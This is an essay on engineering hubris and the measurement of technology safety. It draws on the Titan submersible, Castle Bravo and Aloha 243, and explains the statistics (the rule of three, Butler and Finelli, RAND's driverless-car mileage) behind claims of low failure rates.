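# Engineering hubris and the deployment of technologies whose safety has not been measured

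## What it takes to measure the safety of a technology

Engineering hubris about safety means acting on a stronger claim than the available evidence supports, when the people responsible could have seen the gap. Engineers have put bridges, aircraft, reactors, medical machines and software into service on such claims. One well-known case is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what builders of artificial intelligence could learn from older disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) blame overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, who discounted the incidents as they came in.

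To fairly call such a case hubris in hindsight, one has to know what evidence of the machine's safety existed, and what evidence anyone could have had before it was used on the first patient. Answering both questions requires some vocabulary.

### Hazard, accident, risk, reliability, safety

Engineers use the words "accident" and "hazard" more narrowly than most speakers do. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) defines an accident as an unplanned event that results in a loss, such as a death, a polluted river or a failed space mission. A hazard is an earlier state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft flying closer together than the separation rules allow are in a hazardous state, and whether they collide depends on the weather, the visibility and how alert the pilots are.

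Leveson's definition of a hazard deliberately excludes any state that a system must enter to do its job. Being airborne is not a hazard under this definition, even though an aircraft in flight can always crash, because an aircraft has to fly. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American defence programmes, defines a hazard more loosely, as any real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. It defines risk as a combination of how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. Specialists still argue about these terms. Ladkin, a computer scientist, accepts an earlier survey by Leveson as the definitive account of engineering usage, but argues that its definitions of hazard and risk fail on a simple example. The dispute matters less for measurement if whoever reports a number also states which events it includes.

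The defence standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. Hardly any moving system would meet this definition if it were taken literally. Leveson (2020) still defends the absolute wording in *Safety III*. She notes that few of us would call a bank account secure if thieves broke into it only twice a month, and argues that an absolute definition lets people measure how close a system comes to the ideal.

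Measuring a system's safety means putting an upper bound on how often it causes harm in real use, and supporting that bound with evidence from that use or from tests shown to represent it. The bound is usually a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, mile, flight or request. For safety, the failures to count are the harmful ones, which can happen even when no part breaks.

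Reliability is different from safety. It is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates the difference with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The landing software treated those signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the descent engines. The craft crashed. The legs and software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. The error was in how the designers had combined them. A machine can also be unreliable but quite safe, if it shuts down harmlessly at every small fault.

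The safety of a technology depends on its surroundings as much as its design. Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is much more dangerous in the mall. A safety measurement therefore has to cover the whole system in a particular setting, not just a gun, an engine or a program on its own, and it may be worthless if the setting changes.

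### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about safety comes from calculation, tests before use, and the service record, which is what people have observed of a system in ordinary use. The evidence becomes available in roughly that order.

Engineers can begin calculating a system's safety while they are still designing it. In probabilistic risk assessment, for instance, analysts estimate the chances of part failures and other events and combine them into the chance of an accident. *Engineering a Safer World* cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 percent of the decisions most critical to safety during early concept development, long before there is anything to test. Calculation can show them which parts deserve attention and which of two layouts is better. But the final number is correct only if the analysts listed every important path to an accident and had sound figures for each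 step. A calculation that counted only part failures would have missed the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no part failed.

Official risk levels are sometimes assigned without any calculation. The Department of Defense prefers representative data on how often a hazard occurs, but where such data are missing, programmes following its standard choose a probability from verbal descriptions, such as "Unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item." A hazard that fits that description and could cause a death has a risk level of "Serious". A reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether it is based on records or an engineer's judgement.

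Tests need a working system, or at least working parts, but they need not expose the public to the technology. A failed test is strong evidence that a fault exists, and engineers can then look for it. A passed test is weaker evidence because it covers only the conditions that the testers thought to set up. Kroll and colleagues point out that checking a system against its specification depends on having anticipated the full range of situations in which people will use it. Leveson writes that engineers could once test simple designs exhaustively, but that today's complex systems have too many possible states. Even a long run of passes cannot show that the failure rate is zero. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

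The service record is the only evidence of safety that comes from real use, and it is the last to become available. It measures safety only if accidents are counted relative to the amount of use. Roberts, a researcher on organisations, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that in most dangerous activities, something could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with one fatal accident every day would pass Roberts's test. They call instead for accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time. On that measure, landing aircraft on carriers, a favourite example of high reliability, has a rather high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

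A good record can also mislead when it comes from a different version of the technology. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner had already performed successfully in a military tanker, the KC-46. The airliner's version differed in important ways that the pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A service record can establish how often a type of aircraft crashes but still leave its operators wrong about why, because investigators choose which causes to list. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the official finding on the 1979 crash of a DC-10 at Chicago blamed a crack from faulty maintenance and left out a design error that let the slats on the wing retract after damage. The manufacturer therefore did not have to change the design, and later accidents involved the same flaw. In *Analysing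 the 1993 Warsaw Accident with a WB-Graph*, Höhl and Ladkin found a similar omission in the report on an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw, killing two people. The body of the report mentions fundamental causal factors that its list of causes omits.

Despite these faults, the service record corrects the other evidence. The Department of Defense allows for this in its standard, under which reports from the field may reveal new hazards or show that a known risk is higher or lower than engineers had thought. Some risks do turn out to be lower, but engineers may discover that a risk is higher only after people have been hurt or killed. People in aviation say that "checklists are written in blood", a saying Kroll and colleagues quote, because of these injuries and deaths.

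### Four states of knowledge

The rate at which a technology causes harm is measured and low, measured and high, not yet measured, or not measurable before use.

A system's risk is "measured and low" if a well-supported bound on it lies below what people will tolerate, and "measured and high" if the known rate lies above that threshold. The threshold is not an engineering quantity. In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. Leveson counts "how safe is safe enough" among them because the answer depends on values. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in an accident table and still disagree about whether the rate is low.

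"Not yet measured" means that somebody could obtain the evidence but nobody has. This is common and not in itself a disgrace. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, some of them with a backup. At any time, it flew with over 3,000 waivers, which are permissions to fly before engineers have completely resolved a potential problem. They argue that if operators had to resolve every uncertainty before use, most high-risk systems would have to shut down, along with important services that depend on them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't address which uncertainties remain or how large they are.

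The safety of a technology is "not measurable before use" when no feasible programme of tests could establish it, either because the failure is so rare that tests long enough to catch it would outlast the product, or because nobody can reproduce the conditions of real use in advance. Weinberg's description fits here as well, since how often such a system will cause harm is a question of fact that nobody can answer before release. This condition is harder to resolve than "not yet measured", where a developer can work for another year and find out. Here another year of the same tests adds little, and the missing evidence can come only from some kind of release, however limited.

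A lack of evidence about a technology's risk does not show that the technology is safe or that it is dangerous. Developers who have found no danger can easily report that there is none, which treats a risk that has not been measured as one that has been measured and is low. Opponents make the opposite mistake when they assume that a technology is dangerous because nobody has measured its risk.

The remark that there has been no accident so far makes the developer's version of the mistake especially tempting, because the remark is true in so many circumstances. A system with a low failure rate will usually have a clean record. So will a system that nobody has measured, provided people have not used it much: a device that harms one user in a thousand has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first hundred uses without hurting anyone. If measurement before use is impossible, the system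 has no service record at the moment of release, and the remark is trivially true. Only "measured and high" conflicts with it, since that verdict rests on failures that somebody has counted. (Even there, a developer whose product had failed only in tests could truthfully say that it had injured nobody in service.)

Leveson's definition of a hazard helps explain how a dangerous practice can continue for years without an accident. A hazard leads to an accident only under certain surrounding conditions, and these are often absent. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open a few years earlier and arrived without incident, so a tally of accidents would have counted that voyage as a success.

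### The arguments and where they come from

Critics of hasty deployment have drawn three arguments from cases like these.

1. Developers underestimate how complex real use is, so their tests and calculations miss the conditions and interactions from which many accidents come.
2. Limited data can reveal little about rare failures, so a developer who extrapolates from a short clean record to a very low failure rate claims more than the data support.
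3. A developer who learns about safety from accidents makes other people pay for the lesson, and many of those people never agreed to pay.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone may think that engineers foresee real use fairly well but still doubt how much a hundred trials without a failure prove. Someone else may fully accept that the evidence is weak but think it is fair to learn from accidents as long as users know the odds.

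The arguments about complexity and limited data come mostly from accident research. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the field's earliest formal models came from industrial safety, which first focused on hazards such as open blades and unprotected belts, and engineers later applied the same models to complex technical systems. The study of accidents in such systems took a new direction after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Charles Perrow then argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in some technologies because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and affect one another too quickly for operators to step in. Dulac and colleagues credit him with identifying what makes such systems dangerous but think he was too pessimistic about remedies, because he considered only backup parts and safety devices when designers can often remove a hazard altogether.

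The ethical argument owes more to technology assessment, the study of a new technology's likely effects on society, done largely to inform public decisions. The field began in the United States in the 1960s with work on supersonic transport, pollution and the ethics of genetic screening. Its best-known problem is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it does and has become hard to change by the time they find out.

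## Hubris, negligence and honest error

According to the arguments about complexity and limited data, developers claimed more than they knew. Accusing them of hubris is meaningful only if some developers are innocent of it. Hubris here means acting on a stronger claim than the evidence supports when somebody could have seen the gap.

This definition requires neither arrogance nor an accident. A modest committee can overstate a margin of safety, and engineers who open a bridge based on a calculation they had no good reason to trust have acted with hubris even if the bridge happens to stand for a century.

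Negligence is a failure to take the care that a competent person would take, and someone can be negligent without claiming that anything is safe. A clear example dates from 2021, two years before the fatal dive of the submersible *Titan*. OceanGate, the American company that built the vessel, had been fastening its front dome with four of the 18 bolts to save time, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). During one launch the bolts sheared and the dome slid away, leaving passengers sitting in an open hull. Nobody was hurt, and OceanGate decided to use all 18 bolts after that.

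Fraud differs from hubris in that a fraudulent developer knows the claim is unsupported. In a disclosed gamble, the developer claims no more than the evidence allows and tells whoever bears the risk what the odds are, as when a test pilot agrees to fly a prototype. An honest error is a claim that the evidence supported but that was false. One project can contain several of these, so the labels fit particular claims better than whole projects or people.

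Three questions help to sort the cases.

1. What did the developers claim, in words or by their actions?
2. What evidence did they have at the time, or could they have obtained with reasonable effort?
3. Who had pointed out the gap between the claim and the evidence, and what answer did they get?

The first question covers actions as well as statements because a company that takes paying passengers to the sea floor is claiming that the hull will hold, regardless of what it says in writing. The third question is included because a dated warning is the best proof that somebody could see the gap, though it is not strictly part of the definition, since a gap can be visible without anyone mentioning it.

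### The *Titan* submersible

The *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. OceanGate had originally wanted a hull that could work at 6,000 metres, with a failure depth 2.25 times that, and last for 10,000 dives. It said the vessel it ended up with could take five people to 4,000 metres, slightly deeper than the wreck, which lies at about 3,880 metres.

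OceanGate made the hull from a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes, and its scale models failed at much shallower depths than it had calculated. For the first design, a stress analysis predicted implosion at about 13,200 metres, but a one-third-scale model imploded at about 4,200. The first full-size hull made cracking noises on several dives in 2019 and then developed a visible crack, and OceanGate eventually scrapped it. For the second design, the analysis predicted implosion at 7,500 metres. One scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and engineers stopped the test of another at 2,500 because it was clearly about to fail. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre, changed the manufacturing process and built the full-size hull that later imploded, killing five people.

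That hull did pass a pressure test to a simulated 4,200 metres in early 2021, and the *Titan* reached the wreck 13 times over the next two summers. This was decent evidence that the hull could survive such a dive when new, but poor evidence of how it would age. OceanGate relied on sensors that picked up the sounds of cracking, and assumed that the hull would deteriorate slowly enough to be retired in time. At the end of the 80th dive, in July 2022, people in the submersible and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The company misread its own data and took the *Titan* back to the depth of the wreck four days later. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated, and that OceanGate should have taken the vessel out of service immediately after that dive.

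OceanGate at first planned to have its submersible "classed", meaning that an independent society would review the plans, witness critical tests and survey the vessel. It abandoned this plan in 2018. That year, members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee drafted a letter to Stockton Rush, the chief executive, expressing "unanimous concern", and dozens of people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory said that Rush received it and called classification "too expensive" and "not doable". In 2019, OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve an expedition in the cracked hull. The company cancelled the trip but dismissed him soon afterwards.

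OceanGate responded publicly that classification cannot ensure safety by itself, since it does not properly cover how a crew operates the vessel from day to day. That is true, but it is a reason to add operational checks to classification rather than to skip it.

The *Titan* therefore easily meets the definition of hubris, but hubris may not fully explain the disaster. In its own investigation, published in August 2025, the US Coast Guard found that the primary factors were inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*. The Maritime Executive reports that the Coast Guard also accused Rush of trying to misrepresent the *Titan* as indestructible, and gCaptain reports that it found OceanGate had exploited gaps in regulation. If Rush knew the vessel was weak, he deceived his passengers. But he was piloting it when it imploded, which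 suggests he believed at least most of what he told them.

The dives were not a disclosed gamble, even though OceanGate's website eventually described the *Titan* as an "experimental submersible". Passengers would have had to know the odds, and OceanGate could not have told them. The NTSB found that the company had tested the hull too little to know its actual strength or durability.

### Castle Bravo

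On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, where its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

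Bravo's unexpectedly high yield is usually attributed to the lithium in its fuel. About 40 percent of that lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to react, and the rest was lithium-7. A fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The tritium adds fusion fuel, and the surplus neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, treats Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling because the yield calculation left out lithium-7.

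In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) blames the disaster on "hubris and incompetence". In the discussion below the article, however, he doubts that the designers simply ignored lithium-7. His understanding is that they were unsure how well it would burn and had already planned to test it. If he is right, they misjudged how well lithium-7 would burn rather than overlooking it.

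Safety planning for the Castle Bravo nuclear test was meant to allow for a yield of 15 megatons, not just the predicted 6. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, report that Los Alamos sent the test's scientific leaders this upper limit eleven days before the explosion, though it did not expect a yield that high. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for institutions with a stake in the story, Los Alamos and a defence agency, but they cite dated messages. On this account, the designers were open about how uncertain the yield was, which does not look like hubris.

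The planners' claim about fallout was much weaker. In 1952 the United States tested a 10-megaton device called Mike at another atoll, Eniwetok, after evacuating the nearest inhabited atoll. Afterwards monitors found surprisingly little fallout and could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. Many of those involved concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Wellerstein points out that Mike's fallout had blown over open sea, while the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands. Budgets were tight for Castle, and the planners decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating anyone.

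Their forecast treated the debris as a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. Bravo's cloud instead spread above that level until it was about 100 miles wide, and coarse radioactive grains fell rapidly from it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. Union, a later test in the same series, yielded only 7 megatons, but its cloud was already 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

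Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that fallout might have come from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners agreed that nobody should rely on the stratosphere to trap debris without definite proof, and they added margins, such as counting twelve hours of fallout where past experience suggested six. But they also assumed that anything falling from the stratosphere would take more than twelve hours to land and would be harmless by then. They had only one comparable explosion to go on, and 95 percent of its debris was unaccounted for, yet they left people on the atolls as if they knew where it had gone. This was hubris, though milder than in the case of the *Titan*, because the planners took the objection seriously but got the answer wrong.

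### Epistemic accidents

A defender of the Castle planners could reply that their belief was reasonable but false. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) calls this kind of disaster an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a technological assumption turns out to be wrong even though people had reasonable and logical grounds for holding it beforehand.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and killed, and 65 people were injured, but the pilots managed to land. The aircraft's designers had expected any rupture to be small. They had divided the metal skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps around each panel to redirect a spreading crack, so that a tear would open a single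 flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

Boeing had tested the fuselage thoroughly. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, without major cracks. Unlike the test section, the aircraft in Hawaii was 19 years old, its metal sheets were imperfectly bonded, and warm salt water had crept between them and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed around the rivets. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow past 40 inches between inspections. They had not realised that a row of them could suddenly join into one.

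Downer argues that epistemic accidents are bound to happen because engineers have to build on theories and judgements that may be false. In Perrow's normal accidents, by contrast, several familiar faults combine by bad luck. The same combination will probably never recur, but a false belief will keep causing the same accident until somebody corrects it. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in innovative systems, where engineers have less experience, and engineers learn more from them. After the Aloha accident, the industry changed how it thought about metal fatigue and ageing fuselages.

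Aloha 243 is an imperfect example. The National Transportation Safety Board called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, though the airline protested that it had followed the rules, and the industry had known for years that early 737s had bonding flaws that led to cracks in the skin. Downer admits that knowledgeable readers may prefer a more conventional explanation, but says his argument would hold without the example. If some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best-founded engineering beliefs can be false, then some accidents must come from well-founded false beliefs.

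That reasoning shows that such accidents exist, but not how common they are, and Downer himself expects many accidents, perhaps most, to come from avoidable failings. He also offers no simple rule for telling which accidents are blameless, but the second and third questions of the test help with this. Aloha is closer to honest error than to hubris, because the evidence did mostly support the claim that a rupture would stay small, and Downer names nobody who had warned that cracks could join up in this way.

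The same defence works fairly well for the lithium mistake at Castle Bravo. If the designers considered lithium-7 and had some reason to think it would burn poorly, their mistake was epistemic. It also recurred, as Downer would expect. According to *The Black Hole Case*, a later test, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, three times the prediction, for the same reason.

The defence fails for the fallout because the planners could have obtained the missing evidence. After Bravo, they arranged at short notice for water samples to be collected over a large area of open ocean, and at the Yankee test nine weeks later, these samples were enough to map the fallout. Nobody had done this for Mike. The planners could also have moved the islanders first, as they had in 1952. If new technology is especially prone to false assumptions, as Downer argues, its developers have even more reason to allow for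 error. The Castle scientists allowed for enough error in the yield, which matched their upper limit, but not in the fallout.

### Are experts generally too confident?

To find out whether overconfidence is common among experts, researchers need to collect predictions with stated ranges and check how often the true value falls inside them, because two disasters can't show how common it is.

For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high a test embankment on a clay foundation could be built before it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty well, about half of the ranges should have contained the actual failure height, but none of them did.

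If the seven had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven ranges would have missed only once in 128 trials. Their errors were probably not independent, since they were all predicting the same embankment and could have shared a mistaken assumption. The seven misses are therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than seven independent misses would be. Still, a client who had consulted all seven would have received only ranges that were too narrow or in the wrong place.

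Physicists publish measurements of quantities such as the speed of light along with an estimate of the possible error. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that the stated errors were consistently too small. In 1941, for instance, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error.

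These physicists were not trying to sell anything or meet a launch date, and they were trained in repeated measurement. So commercial pressure can't be the only cause of overconfidence, though it may make it worse. One likely reason is that scientists can calculate the random scatter in their measurements but have to guess at the errors they haven't thought of. An engineer calculating the strength of a new hull has the same difficulty.

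Neither study shows that a particular expert acted with hubris. An expert can be too confident without any visible sign of it, and nobody relied on Birge's number to open a bridge or launch a vessel. But after studies like these, experts know that they and their peers tend to give ranges that are too narrow. An engineer who goes ahead on a narrow range today, without outside checks or an extra margin, is ignoring a gap between confidence and accuracy that is easier to see than it was in 1954.

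### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic may say that people call a decision hubris only after it has gone badly. Psychologists have good evidence for part of this complaint. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those he told rated the ending they were given as more likely than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

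Accident investigators always know the outcome of the events they study. The British sociologist Barry Turner, who studied disasters in the 1970s, found that unheeded warnings invariably preceded them. Downer replies that many such warnings can be recognized as warnings only afterwards. Before the Aloha accident, an expert could have looked directly at the cracks around the rivets without knowing what they meant.

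Dated documents reduce this problem. Later knowledge cannot have changed the 2018 letter to Rush or Plank's 1953 report. But the writer still chooses which documents to quote. The Castle records, for example, also show that in 1953 Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, warned that very large explosions might set off typhoons. The scientific director discounted his argument, and the commander withdrew the report containing it. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a study of the Castle tests found no such effect. Pate was also one of the strongest believers in the theory that the stratosphere would trap the fallout. Before Mike, oceanographers had warned that they could not rule out a destructive tsunami, and none came. A history of Bravo that quotes Plank and leaves out these other warnings makes the true one look much easier to recognise than it was.

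Studying only the projects that ended in disaster causes a similar distortion. Suppose a hundred projects go ahead despite a written warning and two of them end in disaster. Investigators who study those two will find an ignored warning in each and may conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster, even though the other 98 projects avoided it. Some of the developers of those 98 may still have acted with hubris, since luck doesn't improve the evidence they had, but investigators cannot tell from accident files alone how well warnings predict accidents.

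A fair sample would have to include every project of a given kind that went into service in a given period, whether or not it later failed. For each project, researchers would record the safety claim, the evidence and any objections as they stood on the day of release. People who did not know the outcome would then judge whether the claim went beyond the evidence. Researchers would compare the failures with the successes only after those judgments were made. The embankment and physical-constants studies already have some of these features, because the experts committed to a range before anyone knew the right answer.

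The sample would also need projects that somebody stopped. In 2019 OceanGate cancelled its first expedition to the *Titanic* after the hull cracked and its director of engineering refused to approve the trip. The refusal may have saved several lives, but the public knows about it mainly because a different hull imploded four years later.

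## How much a clean test record proves

The number of tests a system passed is sometimes enough to show that a safety claim went too far, even if nobody finds a warning letter. Under the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Developers need other evidence to claim a lower rate.

### Where the three comes from

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run is improbable, so seeing one counts against a large *p*. By convention, statisticians reject any *p* under which a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

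(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 99 percent confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives about 4.6/*n*.

Suppose a company sends 1,000 test requests to an AI model and gets 1,000 harmless replies. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the public then sends the model 100 million requests a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company cannot show that from these tests. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, it would need about 300 million trials without a failure, which is equal to three days of traffic.

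Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the 95 percent figure means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This is easy to mistake for the probability that the tested system is better than the bound, which depends partly on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The derivation also assumes that future runs will resemble the tested ones and that every failure was noticed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an operating system in critical equipment and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, far more than the rule requires. But the rule counts independent trials, and one trial of an operating system is everything between switching it on and switching it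 off. Hardly any such sequence of inputs occurs twice, so the client has no obvious way to show that future runs will resemble the logged ones. Missed failures also weaken the result. If the people grading the 1,000 AI replies overlook half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent.

Whether test outcomes are independent matters more as a clean run gets longer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor could justify if she had some doubt about that independence. Her confidence rises with the first clean trials but eventually falls towards zero, because easy conditions tend to persist. A car that meets only light traffic for months can build up a perfect record while being quite unreliable, so a long enough perfect record starts to look like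 evidence of light traffic.

### Systems that must almost never fail

These limits hardly matter for a spam filter, but they are severe when failures have to be extremely rare. For software that flies an aircraft, the traditional requirement is a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test such software by running it. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers could run several copies at once, but these systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely cover more than 10. The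 expected wait is 114,000 years with 10 copies, and still 114 years with 10,000. This is only the time to see one failure, which would give a very rough estimate of the rate. A clean run long enough to satisfy the rule of three would take three times as long.

A developer might hope to do better by fixing faults as they appear. Each repair should make the next failure rarer, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to this improvement and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after its first repair to 0.08 percent after its sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Software that handles 10 inputs a second processes 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so keeping the chance of failure per mission to one in a billion requires a chance of no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.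 The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs.

Engineers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it, and it would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, the expected search would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that a line fitted to six repairs still holds after twenty. The model saves some testing, but its prediction is so far from anything observed that nobody could check it.

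Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. The system then fails only when two versions go wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

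Better programs might fail more independently, but testing could not show whether they did. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they really coincide once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably turn up no coincidence, and the testers will believe the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

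Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, published a parallel argument in the same year. They asked how much a period of clean operation should increase people's initial confidence in a system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls their conclusion that if the goal for an airliner is at most one accident in a billion hours, the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to that confidence.

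A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Anyone who believes it will last a billion hours must be relying on something other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence offered for such claims and also found it too weak.

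### How many miles would be enough

Driverless cars face a less extreme version of the problem, because human drivers set a lower standard than airliners do. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the study appeared, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

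One death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would have to count 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20 percent below the human one, researchers would need more than 11 billion miles to show reliably that the cars were safer. If it were only 5 percent lower, they would need 215 billion miles, because detecting a smaller difference takes a larger sample.

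Safety is much easier to demonstrate for injuries and crashes. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate at least that low. A run without any injuries is unlikely, but a large company could drive most of the distances required even if some injuries and crashes occurred.

In the mailing-list exchange, a member called Derek Jones dismissed the calculation of a 400-year test as "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He pointed out that a fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether anyone could justify mass operation in advance, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars is mass operation. The public would be taking part in the test as soon as those cars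 were on the road.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's published safety data. Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving on similar streets in the same areas, and finds 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. Those percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which are gaps too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

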